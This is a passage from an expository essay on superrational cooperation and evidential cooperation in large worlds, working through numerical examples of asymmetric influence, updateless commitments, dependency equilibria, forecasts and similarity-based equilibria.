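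The limit applies to the average, so an unusual agent could still be negatively correlated with most others. Oesterheld relies on the limit only for agents who have no reason to think themselves special. An agent who knows of a large asymmetry between herself and the others may have a reason to think so.

### Commitments and hunches

Ann had a reason to follow the rule before she knew her role, when she was equally likely to be in either position. Gloor, in his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that agents are ever that neutral. He imagines sharing a pizza with his brother. They would normally split it in half, but this time he is hungrier and likes pizza more. Either brother could have been the hungrier one, so it seems they should have agreed in advance that whoever was hungrier would get more. An updateless agent acts as if it had made such an agreement.

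Even someone who has thought little about different value systems probably has a rough idea whether her own would benefit from an updateless compromise. If she commits to one because she expects to benefit, she cannot assume that agents who don't expect to benefit will commit too. Gloor writes, "Small asymmetries can break the entanglement of decision algorithms". He is discussing only updateless compromise, not superrational cooperation in general, and he says parts of his section are probably confused.

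The effect of a small asymmetry depends on the gains. With an even chance of either role, Ann should commit if r is above 0.1, because the giver loses 1 unit and the receiver gains 10. If she suspects she has a 60% chance of being the giver, her expected gain from committing is 0.4 × 10r − 0.6, so she needs r above 0.15. An agent who suspects a 40% chance needs r above only about 0.07. If r is 0.3, both should commit.

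But suppose the receiver gains only 1.2 units. With an even chance of either role, an agent should commit if r is above about 0.83. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of being the giver, her expected gain from committing is 0.4 × 1.2r − 0.6, which is negative even if r is 1, so she should refuse. An agent who thinks she has a 60% chance of being the receiver would still expect to gain if both committed, but her willingness is no longer evidence that the other will commit, because it depends on a hunch the other does not share.

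## The case that it is a matter of degree

Whether a hunch about her role should stop an agent from committing depended on the gains. A middle position on asymmetry generalizes this. On this view, differences between agents seldom leave influence at 1 or cut it to 0. They usually lower it to something in between, often by more for one agent than for the other, and the case for cooperating depends on how much the agents can still gain from it.

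### Two agents with unequal influence

Two unlike agents each have their own threshold for cooperating. Suppose Alice loses c_A by cooperating and gains b_A if Bob cooperates, and let r_A be her influence over him. Bob's figures are c_B, b_B and r_B. Cooperation pays for both only if

r_A × b_A > c_A and r_B × b_B > c_B

If Bob would gain too little to meet his threshold, Alice can't count on him to cooperate, however much she would gain. With fixed contributions, she can't pass any of her gain to him.

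She can pass some on if one of them can vary the size of the contribution. Suppose Bob can scale his by any factor k, so that it costs him k × c_B and brings Alice k × b_A. Alice then needs k to be above c_A / (r_A × b_A), and Bob needs it to be below r_B × b_B / c_B. Some value of k satisfies them both whenever

r_A × r_B × (b_A / c_A) × (b_B / c_B) > 1

Finnveden derives the same condition, that the product of the two influences and the two leverages must exceed 1. Alice's leverage is how much she can benefit Bob per unit of her own loss. In his earlier example, where Alice's $1 brought Bob $5, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, and any payment from Bob between $2 and $2.50 benefits them both. If each influence were 0.4, the product would be 0.8. Alice would then need more than $2.50 and Bob would send less than $2, so they could not trade.

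Two agents can have unequal influence even if they agree on every probability. Suppose the probability that Alice cooperates is 0.5, that Bob cooperates is 0.1, and that both cooperate is 0.08.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Alice defects | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If Alice cooperates, Bob's chance of cooperating is 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16. If she defects, it is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the difference, r_A, is 0.12. If Bob cooperates, Alice's chance is 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8, and if he defects, it is 0.42 / 0.9, or about 0.47, so the difference, r_B, is about 0.33. The two influences multiply to 0.04, so a deal exists only if the product of the benefit-to-cost ratios exceeds 25.

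Bob has nearly three times as much influence over Alice as she has over him because he rarely cooperates. His cooperation is therefore strong evidence that something is favouring cooperation, whereas Alice's is weaker evidence because she cooperates half the time anyway. Both influences are calculated from the same covariance, the probability that both cooperate minus the product of their separate probabilities, which is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. Dividing it by the variance of Alice's choice, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives r_A, and dividing it by the variance of Bob's, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, gives r_B. So r_A × r_B is the covariance squared over the product of the variances, which is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. Here the correlation is 0.2.

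The square is positive whether the covariance is positive or negative. If the covariance were −0.03, both influences would be negative. Their product would still be positive, but each agent's cooperation would make the other's less likely, so neither should cooperate. The product condition therefore applies only when both influences are positive.

A difference in how often two agents cooperate also limits how closely their choices can be linked. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability 0.5 and Bob with probability 0.1. Even if Bob cooperated only when Alice did, his chance of cooperating given that she did would be 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Her influence would then be 0.2 and his about 0.56, so the product of the ratios would still have to exceed 9. Two agents who each cooperate half the time could match each other perfectly.

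When agents have unequal influence, one needs a larger return than the other to cooperate. Using the figures in the table, Alice needs a benefit of more than 8.3 times her cost, while Bob needs more than three times his. Suppose she can pay $1 to give him $30, and he can send her any sum. She needs more than $8.33, and he gains by sending anything under $10, so they can agree on $9. If her $1 gave him only $20, he would send less than $6.67, which is too little for her, and the deal would fail.

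### Agents who assign different probabilities

The squared correlation determines the terms on which Alice and Bob can cooperate only if they use the same probability table. If they have different priors, each calculates their influence from a different table. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob will match her choice, while Bob thinks the two choices are independent. Alice then calculates her influence as 1, but Bob calculates his as 0, so no benefit is large enough to make him cooperate.

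Disagreement can also make a deal easier. Suppose Alice and Bob each think that they themselves cooperate a tenth of the time and that the other cooperates half the time, and both put the chance of joint cooperation at 0.08. Each then sees their own cooperation as rarer than the other's, and so as stronger evidence that the other cooperates too, and each puts their own influence at 0.33. The product of their benefit-to-cost ratios has to exceed only 9, compared with 25 if they agreed on either table.

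Experience can't easily settle such a disagreement. An agent's influence is the difference between two probabilities, one if she cooperates and one if she defects. She will do only one of the two, so at most one of the probabilities can be tested. In ECL, neither can be, because she never learns what distant agents did. Alice and Bob could still compare the methods behind their estimates, perhaps by checking how well each method predicts agents they can observe.

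### Whole populations

Finnveden extends the product condition from two agents to two large groups. He imagines "clippers", who care only about how many paperclips exist, and "staplers", who care only about how many staples exist. A clipper can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while a stapler can make either for $6. A clipper can therefore make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, which gives her a leverage of 6, while a stapler has a leverage of 1. If there were only one of each, and each had an influence of 0.1 over the other, the product would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far too low for a deal.

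Suppose instead that there are vast numbers of both, and that each agent has an influence of 0.2 over every other agent of her own kind. What a clipper makes in her own factory now hardly matters to her. Her main cost in adopting the deal is that other clippers become more likely to adopt it too and to make fewer paperclips, so influence weights her losses as well as her gains. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of clippers and staplers, r_AA a clipper's influence over another clipper, and r_AB her influence over a stapler. She should adopt the deal if

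n_B × r_AB × b_A > n_A × r_AA × c_A

Staplers face the same condition with the letters exchanged. When one side can scale its contribution, the two conditions combine as before, and the numbers of agents cancel:

(r_AB × r_BA) / (r_AA × r_BB) × (b_A / c_A) × (b_B / c_B) > 1

In the example this comes to 0.01 / 0.04 × 6 = 1.5, so the groups can trade even though a lone pair could not. If the groups are the same size, each stapler has to make between two and three paperclips for every one that each clipper gives up. If there are ten times as many staplers, each has to make only a tenth as many paperclips, but a deal is still possible. Finnveden warns that disagreement about the groups' relative sizes could hinder a deal, since each agent might reasonably take her own existence as evidence that her kind is common.

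The absolute strength of the influences also cancels out. If all four were a hundredth as large, the result would still be 1.5. Only the ratio of an agent's influence over the other kind to her influence over her own matters. Ann, in the earlier example, had sixteen times as much influence over other Anns as over Cys. If that ratio held for both of two groups, the first fraction would be 1/256. If each group could do ten times as much for the other's cause as for its own, the leverages would multiply to 100, which is less than 256, so the groups could not trade. They could trade if each group's influence over the other were more than a tenth of its influence over itself. DiGiovanni, who expects agents to correlate much more with those who share their values, could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that ECL should guide anyone's decisions.

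Finnveden is fairly convinced that the fraction is below 1 in all reasonable situations, but he has not worked out which beliefs would guarantee it. It is sufficient that everyone shares a probability distribution in which the members of each very large group are interchangeable. The fraction is then the squared correlation between the share of clippers who cooperate and the share of staplers who do, so it can't exceed 1. The fraction equals this square because the variance of a large group's share is almost exactly the covariance between two members' choices, and the covariance between the two shares is the covariance between one clipper's choice and one stapler's. In the example, the fraction is 0.25, so the shares have a correlation of 0.5, and the groups behave like two individuals with that correlation.

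### Many weak links

Large numbers may seem to make up for weak influence. If an agent's decision to cooperate raises the chance that each of a billion others will cooperate by one percentage point, she should expect ten million more cooperators. In a donation game with a billion other players, she would give up $5 and expect $20 million in return. This holds even if the others' choices are correlated with one another. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that all billion match her choice and a 99% chance that none of them is linked to her, the expected number is still ten million.

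The argument holds only if their help reaches her. In the donation game, everyone who sends C pays every other player, but an agent in a large universe has to choose whom to help. If ten million new cooperators spread their efforts evenly over a million value systems, hers receives the efforts of ten. The benefits she gets from different cooperators must also be additive. Treutlein assumes this for most of his analysis, and he notes that the assumption excludes anyone who cares about average happiness across the universe, or for whom some good has diminishing returns across the universe as a whole.

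The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't mind what others of her own kind give up. This holds in the donation game, where players care only about their own bank balances. But suppose a billion agents share Alice's cause, and her decision raises the chance that each of them will cooperate by five percentage points. Fifty million more of them then give up a unit of progress, and the ten million cooperators with other values have to contribute more than five units each to make up for it. A larger population therefore helps an agent whose influence is weak over everyone, but not one whose influence is weak only over those who could help her.

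Having many agents also limits the harm from negative correlation. Oesterheld showed that the average covariance among many agents cannot fall far below zero. So if everyone is equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's influences over all the others add up to no less than −1. By cooperating, she would at worst lose the cooperation of one other agent, which is trivial compared with gaining the cooperation of ten million.

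However, this limit gives little reassurance about unlike agents. Suppose there are as many clippers as staplers, every clipper matches every other clipper, every stapler matches every other stapler, and the two groups always do opposite things. The positive covariances within the groups offset the negative ones between them, so the average is exactly at the limit. Yet a clipper who cooperates can be certain that every stapler will defect. Trade depends on the covariances between groups, and these can all be negative without the average falling below the limit. Treutlein mentions a milder version, in which superrational agents take their own cooperation as evidence that other sorts of agent will act uncooperatively. His model instead treats the two sorts as independent.

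### Beliefs that fit together

So far the influences have been given in advance. But an agent's influence depends on what the other agent is likely to do, which depends on the other's view of her. Treutlein points out that an agent can't first settle her conditional beliefs and then choose, because the agent she is reasoning about is trying to do the same. He therefore looks for sets of beliefs that still make sense once everyone acts on them.

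His model is a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure of one another's types. They share a prior over types, and each player updates it when she learns her own type. The standard solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best she can given her beliefs about the others, and her own act gives her no evidence about theirs. If contributions are additive, every player in such an equilibrium just serves her own values.

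Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all players' acts in which every act with positive probability gives its player at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative. Each expected payoff is conditional on the player performing that act, so her act counts as evidence about what the others do.

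If all players are certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on a defection are undefined. The definition of a dependency equilibrium therefore uses a sequence of distributions that approach the equilibrium and give every act a positive probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the probability that both players cooperate is 1 − 1/m and the probability that both defect is 1/m. However large m is, a player who cooperates should expect cooperation and one who defects should expect defection, so cooperating is better. As m grows, the distribution approaches certain cooperation, which is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

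Treutlein gives an example with two equally common types. Each player can either cooperate, producing 2 units for both types' values, or produce 3 for her own type's and none for the other's. Players of the same type always act alike. Let q be the chance that players of the other type cooperate if a given player does, and q′ the chance that they cooperate if she does not.

| | She cooperates | She defects |
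|---|---|---|
| One other player | 3 + q | 4.5 + q′ |
| Ten other players | 12 + 10q | 18 + 10q′ |

With one other player, she should defect even if the types match perfectly, because she would get 4 by cooperating and 4.5 by defecting. With ten others and perfect matching, she would get 22 by cooperating and 18 by defecting, so cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium. For cooperation to be better with ten others, her influence over the other type, q − q′, must be more than 0.6. Adding more players lowers this threshold, but never below 0.5, because half of the others share her values and give up a unit whenever she does.

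Treutlein also generalizes a theorem of Spohn's. In the general version, a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as it would be if everyone served only their own values, however different the types are. Treutlein proves this by constructing beliefs under which anyone who departs from the plan should expect the others to go back to serving themselves, so no one expects to gain by departing. Many plans qualify, and Treutlein argues for choosing among them with John Nash's bargaining rule.

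The theorem gives only modest support to cooperation between unlike agents. It shows that some consistent set of beliefs would make cooperation rational, but not that anyone has grounds for them. There is also a dependency equilibrium in which everyone pursues their own interests, and this is the only kind if the players' acts are independent. Treutlein's definition also requires all players to hold the same beliefs about what each type will do. He considers this too restrictive unless something like repeated play or mutual simulation makes their beliefs match.

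### How fast the gains shrink

To measure the effect of doubt about the other side, Treutlein works through a trade between two types who can each divide their resources between their own values and the other's. A player assigns probability p to any other player's being of her own type and 1 − p to the other type. If the returns to each set of values grow with the square root of the resources spent, then trading raises each type's expected utility by a proportion of

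√(p² + (1 − p)²) / p − 1

He compares this with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster. For several levels of belief in the other type, his formulas give the following gains, where the logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources:

| Probability of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9.4% |
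| 1/100 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

In the square-root case, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability. Someone who thinks the other type is rare expects few agents of that type to help her. Since they think her type is rare too, each of them also spends less on her values. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". With logarithmic returns and ample resources, the first small share spent on a set of values achieves most of what is possible. Even an unlikely partner therefore receives something useful, and the gains fall more nearly in proportion to the probability.

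Doubting that the other type reasons similarly has the same effect as doubting that it exists. Treutlein splits each type into players whose decisions depend on one another and players whose decisions are independent, and he reduces the type's weight by the share in the second group. Suppose half of all agents share Alice's values and half share Bob's, and she thinks that all of her own type but only a tenth of Bob's reason enough like her. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.05, so she counts Bob's type as one agent in eleven. If only a tenth of each type reasoned like her, both weights would be 0.05, and in a large enough universe she could expect the same proportional gain from trade as if everyone did.

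The table may overstate how much real agents would gain, because its two types have equal resources, mirror-image beliefs and a common prior. Treutlein says that dropping the common prior could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail. He is also unsure what happens when there are about as many types as agents. An agent's own contribution might then matter as much as what she could expect from any other type, as in a game with few players.

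### Noisy signals of similarity

Agents who can interact may be able to observe how similar they are, at least roughly. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues (2022) study a prisoner's dilemma in which two people each design a policy to play for them. Cooperating gives the other player G, and defecting gives oneself 1. Before acting, each policy receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. Each designer chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the measure it receives is no higher than that threshold. The actual difference between the policies is the gap between their thresholds.

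Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and both thresholds are 1, so both policies always cooperate. If one designer lowers her threshold by a small amount d, the measured difference rises by d for both policies. The other policy's probability of cooperating falls by d, and hers falls by 2d because her threshold has also fallen. She saves 2d and loses G × d, so she gains nothing from the change if G is at least 2. The other policy's cooperation falls half as fast as hers, so her influence is in effect one half, and the benefit has to be at least twice the cost.

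When G is at least 2, this provably works for uniform noise of any width. The shape of the noise matters more than its width. With bell-shaped noise and G equal to 2, in equilibrium the designers must still choose equal thresholds, which can be no higher than the most likely value of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, each policy then cooperates at most half the time.

They also had neural networks learn a more complicated version of the game, in which full cooperation paid each player −1 and full defection −5. Networks that started from random settings and trained against each other generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first been trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents settled into partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

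Causal decision theorists can agree with every step of this argument without accepting superrationality, because a designer's choice of policy causes the signal that the other policy receives. The results don't transfer directly to ECL, where no signal passes between the agents. But they do show that agents can cooperate on the basis of similarity even when they judge that similarity quite imprecisely.

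One of their theorems covers games in which the players differ. If an outcome gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff, then it is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. But the measure may be odd. When G is 2, for example, one player can always cooperate in equilibrium while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. The theorem's construction uses a measure that treats those two policies as alike but treats one of them as different from its own copy.

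A further theorem rules out such oddities if copies count as least different, the measure treats both players the same, and a large measured difference reveals little about the other policy. If there is an equilibrium where neither player could do better without the other doing worse, then all such equilibria have the same payoffs, and both players get the same amount. The theorem also requires that the game be symmetric and that each player's contribution be separate from the other's. In the proof, a player doing worse than her opponent could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's policy, but this works only if she has the same options and payoffs. Ann could gain nothing by copying Bo, who keeps his units because his help is worth so little to her.

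*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, defines a related equilibrium in which each player has a similarity score between 0 and 1. If all the scores are 0, it is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player does best given what the others do. When all players have the same score, full cooperation is the only equilibrium above 1/2 in some of the paper's games and above 2/3 in others. Under suitable conditions, the best outcome in which everyone acts alike is the only equilibrium even if the scores are unequal, as long as they are all close enough to 1. The definition covers only symmetric games, so players may differ in how similar they consider one another, but not in what they can do or stand to gain.

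## When agents know different things

Agents who would otherwise decide alike can differ in what they know. One may have a good idea of what the other will choose, or know in advance whether a deal will favour her. She may also doubt whether the other reasons superrationally. Each of these affects evidential influence, r, in a different way. Some information makes cooperation easier, but some leaves everyone worse off when they all have it, even though any one agent would want it.

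### Forecasts of the other's choice

In a story by Oesterheld, a player in the donation game writes C, for cooperate, on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and tells her that the staff have watched these games for years and used to bet on the replies. Once their predictions were almost perfect, they began telling all players what the others would do and letting them change their answers. This affected how people played, so the staff adjusted their methods until their forecasts were nearly perfect again. They are highly confident that eighteen of her nineteen fellow players will defect, and the postal worker hands back her card so that she can change her answer.

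The forecast is much better evidence about the others than her own choice is, so she should expect one cooperator whichever letter she sends. She will get $2 if she sends C and $7 if she sends D. If the forecast had been that all nineteen would cooperate, defecting would still have earned her more, $43 instead of $38. The other players heard similar forecasts and reasoned the same way, which is why nearly all of them defect. Oesterheld's slogan for this is "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Any one player could profit from knowing what the others will do, but when they all know, each gets $7 or less instead of $38.

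Less reliable forecasts lower r by less. Suppose Alice thinks that she and Bob are each as likely to cooperate as to defect, and that he will match her choice 80% of the time, so r is 0.6. She then hears a forecast of his choice that is right 90% of the time, whatever she does. If the forecast is that he will defect, his chance of cooperating is about 0.31 if she cooperates and 0.03 if she defects, so r falls to 0.28. A forecast that he will cooperate would lower r by the same amount. With a forecast that is right 99% of the time, r would be about 0.04. For Alice to have reason to cooperate, the benefit would then have to be about 28 times what she gives up by cooperating, compared with 1.7 times before she heard any forecast.

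Bob also loses his reason to cooperate if he knows that Alice has a nearly flawless forecast of his choice, even if he has no forecast of hers. She no longer has a superrational reason to cooperate, so his cooperation is no longer evidence of hers. She could restore his reason by committing to cooperate if and only if he is forecast to cooperate. But he would then be cooperating because she can predict him, which doesn't require them to be similar.

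An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 suggests how people respond to such knowledge. Each participant played some prisoner's dilemmas after learning that the other player had defected, some after learning that the other had cooperated, and some without learning the other's choice. According to figures that Oesterheld quotes from a later paper by Pothos and colleagues, participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know.

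If not knowing the other player's choice had made no difference to how people weighed their options, the last figure would have been between 84% and 97%, depending on what they expected the other player to do. It was at least 21 percentage points lower. Superrational players would behave like this, because their own choice is evidence about the other player's choice only until they learn what it was. Oesterheld argues that neither altruism nor concern for reputation can explain the pattern, since both should make people more willing to cooperate when they learn that the other player has cooperated.

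Oesterheld acknowledges that the standard explanation is irrationality. Someone who doesn't know what the other player did has to work through both cases to see that defecting pays more in each, and may not bother, whereas someone who knows only has to compare two sums of money. Participants may also have vaguely and mistakenly felt that cooperating could cause the other player to cooperate. All these explanations predict more cooperation when the other's choice is unknown, so we can't use the three rates to distinguish between them. Oesterheld also cites a 2009 study by Fischer in which people who thought the other player more likely to choose as they did were more likely to cooperate. But people who have already decided to cooperate might also persuade themselves that others will do the same.

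One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, came close to the superrational argument but defected. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate. He calculated that defecting would then pay about three times as much as cooperating. His estimate came from his own inclination to cooperate, but he treated it as though it had come from the postal worker. If he was typical, he should have revised it when he decided to defect.

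An agent who knows one other agent's choice may still cooperate if somebody else's choice is unknown. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example with three agents who follow evidential decision theory (EDT). Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has the same influence over Carol, and Carol over Alice, but none has any influence in the other direction. This might happen if Alice had already seen evidence of what Carol would do, Bob had seen evidence about Alice, and Carol about Bob.

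Alice should send money to Carol, who has influence over her, even though she has no influence over Carol. If Alice sends $3 to Carol, that is evidence that Bob sends $3 to Alice, so she pays $1 for an expected return of $1.50. If she instead sends money to Bob, the person she can influence, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, the person he can influence.

### Learning which side of a deal one is on

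What an agent learns about her own situation can undo a deal even if she learns nothing about what the other agent will choose. Oesterheld illustrates this with a remote-controlled cake maker. One agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will get two buttons and can press only one. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents don't yet know which. Their decisions about whether to cooperate are perfectly correlated.

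The machine turns out to make vanilla. Suppose that a unit of cake is worth 2 to an agent who gets her favourite flavour and 1 to an agent who doesn't. Without a compromise, each keeps 1 unit, so the strawberry lover gets a utility of 1 and the vanilla lover gets 2. If they work out a compromise only now, it seems natural to give the strawberry lover's utility double weight, because there is less that anyone can do for her. A unit of vanilla cake then counts equally whoever gets it, so each sends the other 1.2 units instead of keeping 1.

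The day before, the agents were in symmetrical positions and would have given their utilities equal weight. With equal weights, the strawberry lover sends 1.2 units to the vanilla lover, who also keeps his own unit. The vanilla lover ends up with 2.2 units, worth 4.4 to him, and the strawberry lover is left with nothing.

| Terms | Strawberry lover gets | Vanilla lover gets | Each expects beforehand |
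|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights chosen once the flavour is known | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Weights fixed beforehand | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that each flavour is equally likely. Before they know the flavour, both agents do best by fixing the weights. Once they know it, the strawberry lover would do better with either of the other arrangements. If the agents can reopen the deal then, each can expect only 1.8 instead of 2.2. Learning one's rank in a hierarchy of power can similarly undo a deal.

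Oesterheld's remedy is for agents to be updateless and keep to the terms they would have fixed the day before. Being updateless usually makes no difference to what an agent does. Someone who bites into a foul apple throws it away, as she would have planned to. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment, is a rare exception. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs her $100, but an updateless agent still pays because she would have committed to it before the toss.

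For the same reason, an updateless strawberry lover sends her vanilla cake away. Updateless players would also defeat the postal worker. If they have all committed to cooperate whatever they hear, a forecast that most of them will defect would be false, so an accurate forecaster could not make it. A player can't achieve this alone, but her commitment benefits her because it is evidence that similar players have made the same one.

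But the agents must commit early enough, because a hunch about who will gain can keep them from agreeing, as Gloor argued in his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Suppose both cake lovers already suspect that the machine makes vanilla. If the chance of strawberry is s, the strawberry lover expects 4.4s from fixing the weights now and 1.2 + 1.2s from waiting, so she should fix them only if s is above 0.375. By the same calculation, the vanilla lover should fix them only if s is below 0.625. If both think s is 0.35, he will want to commit and she will want to wait.

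Agents could avoid the problem by reasoning from a point before anyone suspected anything. Gloor mentions an extreme version in which they start from a "logical prior" over how easy different value systems are to serve, but he says he doesn't understand how this would work. He also doubts that people could honour an updateless compromise after learning that they had lost by it. At most, he thinks it may be reasonable to make a conditional commitment, in which an agent resolves now to honour any past commitment that she later concludes would have been rational.

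Oesterheld expects the problem to be small in ECL, because agents would have to know a lot about the decisions others face throughout the universe to tell which value systems a compromise would favour. He still recommends persuading agents to become updateless before they learn anything that might make them want different terms. His reply shows why detailed forecasts of who will gain would be difficult, but Gloor's objection requires only a rough idea, and someone whose values are hard to serve where they live may reasonably suspect that those values are hard to serve elsewhere.

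Finnveden raises a different difficulty by asking what sort of successor an evidential agent would want to act for her. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can choose either a type that always defects or an updateless type, and two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks Bob has a 50% chance of choosing the updateless type, and she thinks her own choice of successor is no evidence about his. An updateless successor would cooperate, because it would calculate that it was paying $1 for an expected $5.

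Alice should nevertheless choose the defector. Her choice now has no influence over Bob's side, so the defector would save her $1 without losing her anything. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an evidential agent wants her successor to help the agents she herself was correlated with when she chose it, and not to help others merely because the successor is correlated with them. If he is right, updatelessness can preserve a deal between agents who were already correlated, like the two cake lovers, but evidential agents without that correlation have no reason to become updateless for the sake of a deal.

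### When private information helps

Different information can also make cooperation possible. In Platonia's game, the numbers on the letters raised the chance of exactly five replies from about 20% to certainty, provided that everyone settled on the same rule. Without the numbers, if each of the twenty players replies with probability p, the chance is

C(20, 5) × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁵

where C(20, 5) is the number of ways to choose five players from twenty. This is highest when p is 1/4, which gives each player about a 5% chance of winning. With the numbers, each has a 25% chance before she looks at hers.

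The gain shrinks if the players might settle on different rules. Suppose each player independently decides that numbers 1 to 5 should reply with a probability of 95%, and that numbers 16 to 20 should reply otherwise. The chance of exactly five replies is then about 64%. If the probability of settling on 1 to 5 is 80%, the chance falls to about 32%. If players are equally likely to settle on either set, the chance is about 25%. This is still higher than if the players had no numbers, because the ten players in the middle know not to reply.

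The players also have to choose their rule before they look at their numbers, because someone who knew she held number 12 would prefer the set 11 to 15, and the others would have favourite sets too. Oesterheld points out that the rule is equally good for everyone only if nobody already suspects what her number is. A player who suspects hers is high has a reason to favour a different rule, as the strawberry lover did when she suspected a vanilla machine.

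### Whether the other agent reasons superrationally

An agent may know all about the other's circumstances and still not know whether he takes superrationality seriously. Buhler's essay on ECL and priorities required agents to accept compatible decision theories and to reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions are linked. In an *Appendix* to another essay, *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, he works out how confident an agent must be that there is a link. Alice fully accepts superrationality but is unsure about Bob. She assigns probability α to their decisions being linked, in which case they will choose alike. If they are not linked, she thinks he will cooperate with probability Γ. So

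P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) = α + Γ(1 − α)

P(Bob cooperates | Alice defects) = Γ(1 − α)

The difference between these is α, so α equals her influence, r. Buhler notes that being unsure of a complete link is mathematically equivalent to believing in a partial one.

Alice also needs to estimate Γ in some games but not in others. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Alice then gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever Bob does, and she should cooperate if α is above 1/3. Hofstadter's game is the same except that a lone defector gets 5. Cooperating now gets her 2 less if Bob cooperates but only 1 less if he defects, so she needs to estimate Γ, the probability that he cooperates when their choices are not linked. She should cooperate if α is above (1 + Γ) / (3 + Γ), which ranges from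 1/3 if an unlinked Bob never cooperates to 1/2 if he always does. The figure of 0.43 given earlier is the value when Γ is 1/2.

Buhler proves that Γ drops out whenever the payoffs are additive, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends only on her own act and another that depends only on the other player's. The donation game is additive. He leaves open how an agent should estimate Γ in games where it matters. Two of Hofstadter's friends show what an unlinked cooperator can be like. Charles Brenner cooperated because, he said, he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and Chris Morgan cooperated because of a coin toss, so neither choice is evidence of what superrational players do.

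Beliefs about beliefs matter even when payoffs are additive, because α depends on them. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so that an agent should cooperate only if α is above 1/3. Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob reasons superrationally. Even if he does, he will cooperate only if he is confident enough that his decision is linked to hers, and she thinks there is only a 50% chance that he is. If he isn't, he will defect whatever she does. So her α is at most 0.3, and she should defect, although she accepts superrationality and thinks that he probably does too. If Bob can work this out, he should defect as well. Two agents who reason superrationally can therefore fail to cooperate merely because each doubts that the other is confident enough to cooperate.

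These doubts are probably justified between people. Oesterheld is inclined to think that people don't have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life, so someone who does take superrationality seriously is not strongly correlated with the average person. He thinks she can safely refuse to help agents who never cooperate superrationally. Her adopting that rule is evidence that other superrational cooperators do too, but the rule doesn't exclude her. A narrower rule would be riskier, since others might adopt narrow rules that did exclude her.

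Agents who reason superrationally but don't know that certain others exist are a harder case. Oesterheld imagines universes with such simple laws that their inhabitants have little reason to believe in any other universe, and so might cooperate only among themselves. In universes with complicated laws, the hypothesis that there are many universes may be simpler than the hypothesis that there is only one, so people there know that the simple universes may exist. He thinks they should still help the people in the simple universes, because their help would be evidence that they too receive help from agents they have never thought of. The argument needs agents like Cy, who could help Ann although she could do nothing for him. Unless some agents know of the people in complicated universes but are unknown to them, those people would get nothing in return for helping.

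### Looking for evidence of similarity

If so much depends on whether two decisions are linked, it may be worth spending resources to find out. Alice could learn whether Bob makes decisions the way she does, or think harder about what makes decisions correlate. Finnveden asks when evidential agents should spend resources on such evidence. For most of his analysis, he assumes that no agent can observe anything that correlates with another's choice, which excludes cases like the postal worker's.

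In the game where Alice should send money to Carol, suppose that each influence of 0.5 reflects uncertainty. Alice thinks she is equally likely to have complete influence over Bob or none. Bob is equally unsure about his influence over Carol, and Carol about hers over Alice. The three questions are independent, and each agent can pay 10 cents to settle any one of them. Alice can check whether she influences Bob or whether Carol influences her.

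| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected return | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send $3 to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if she influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol influences her | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

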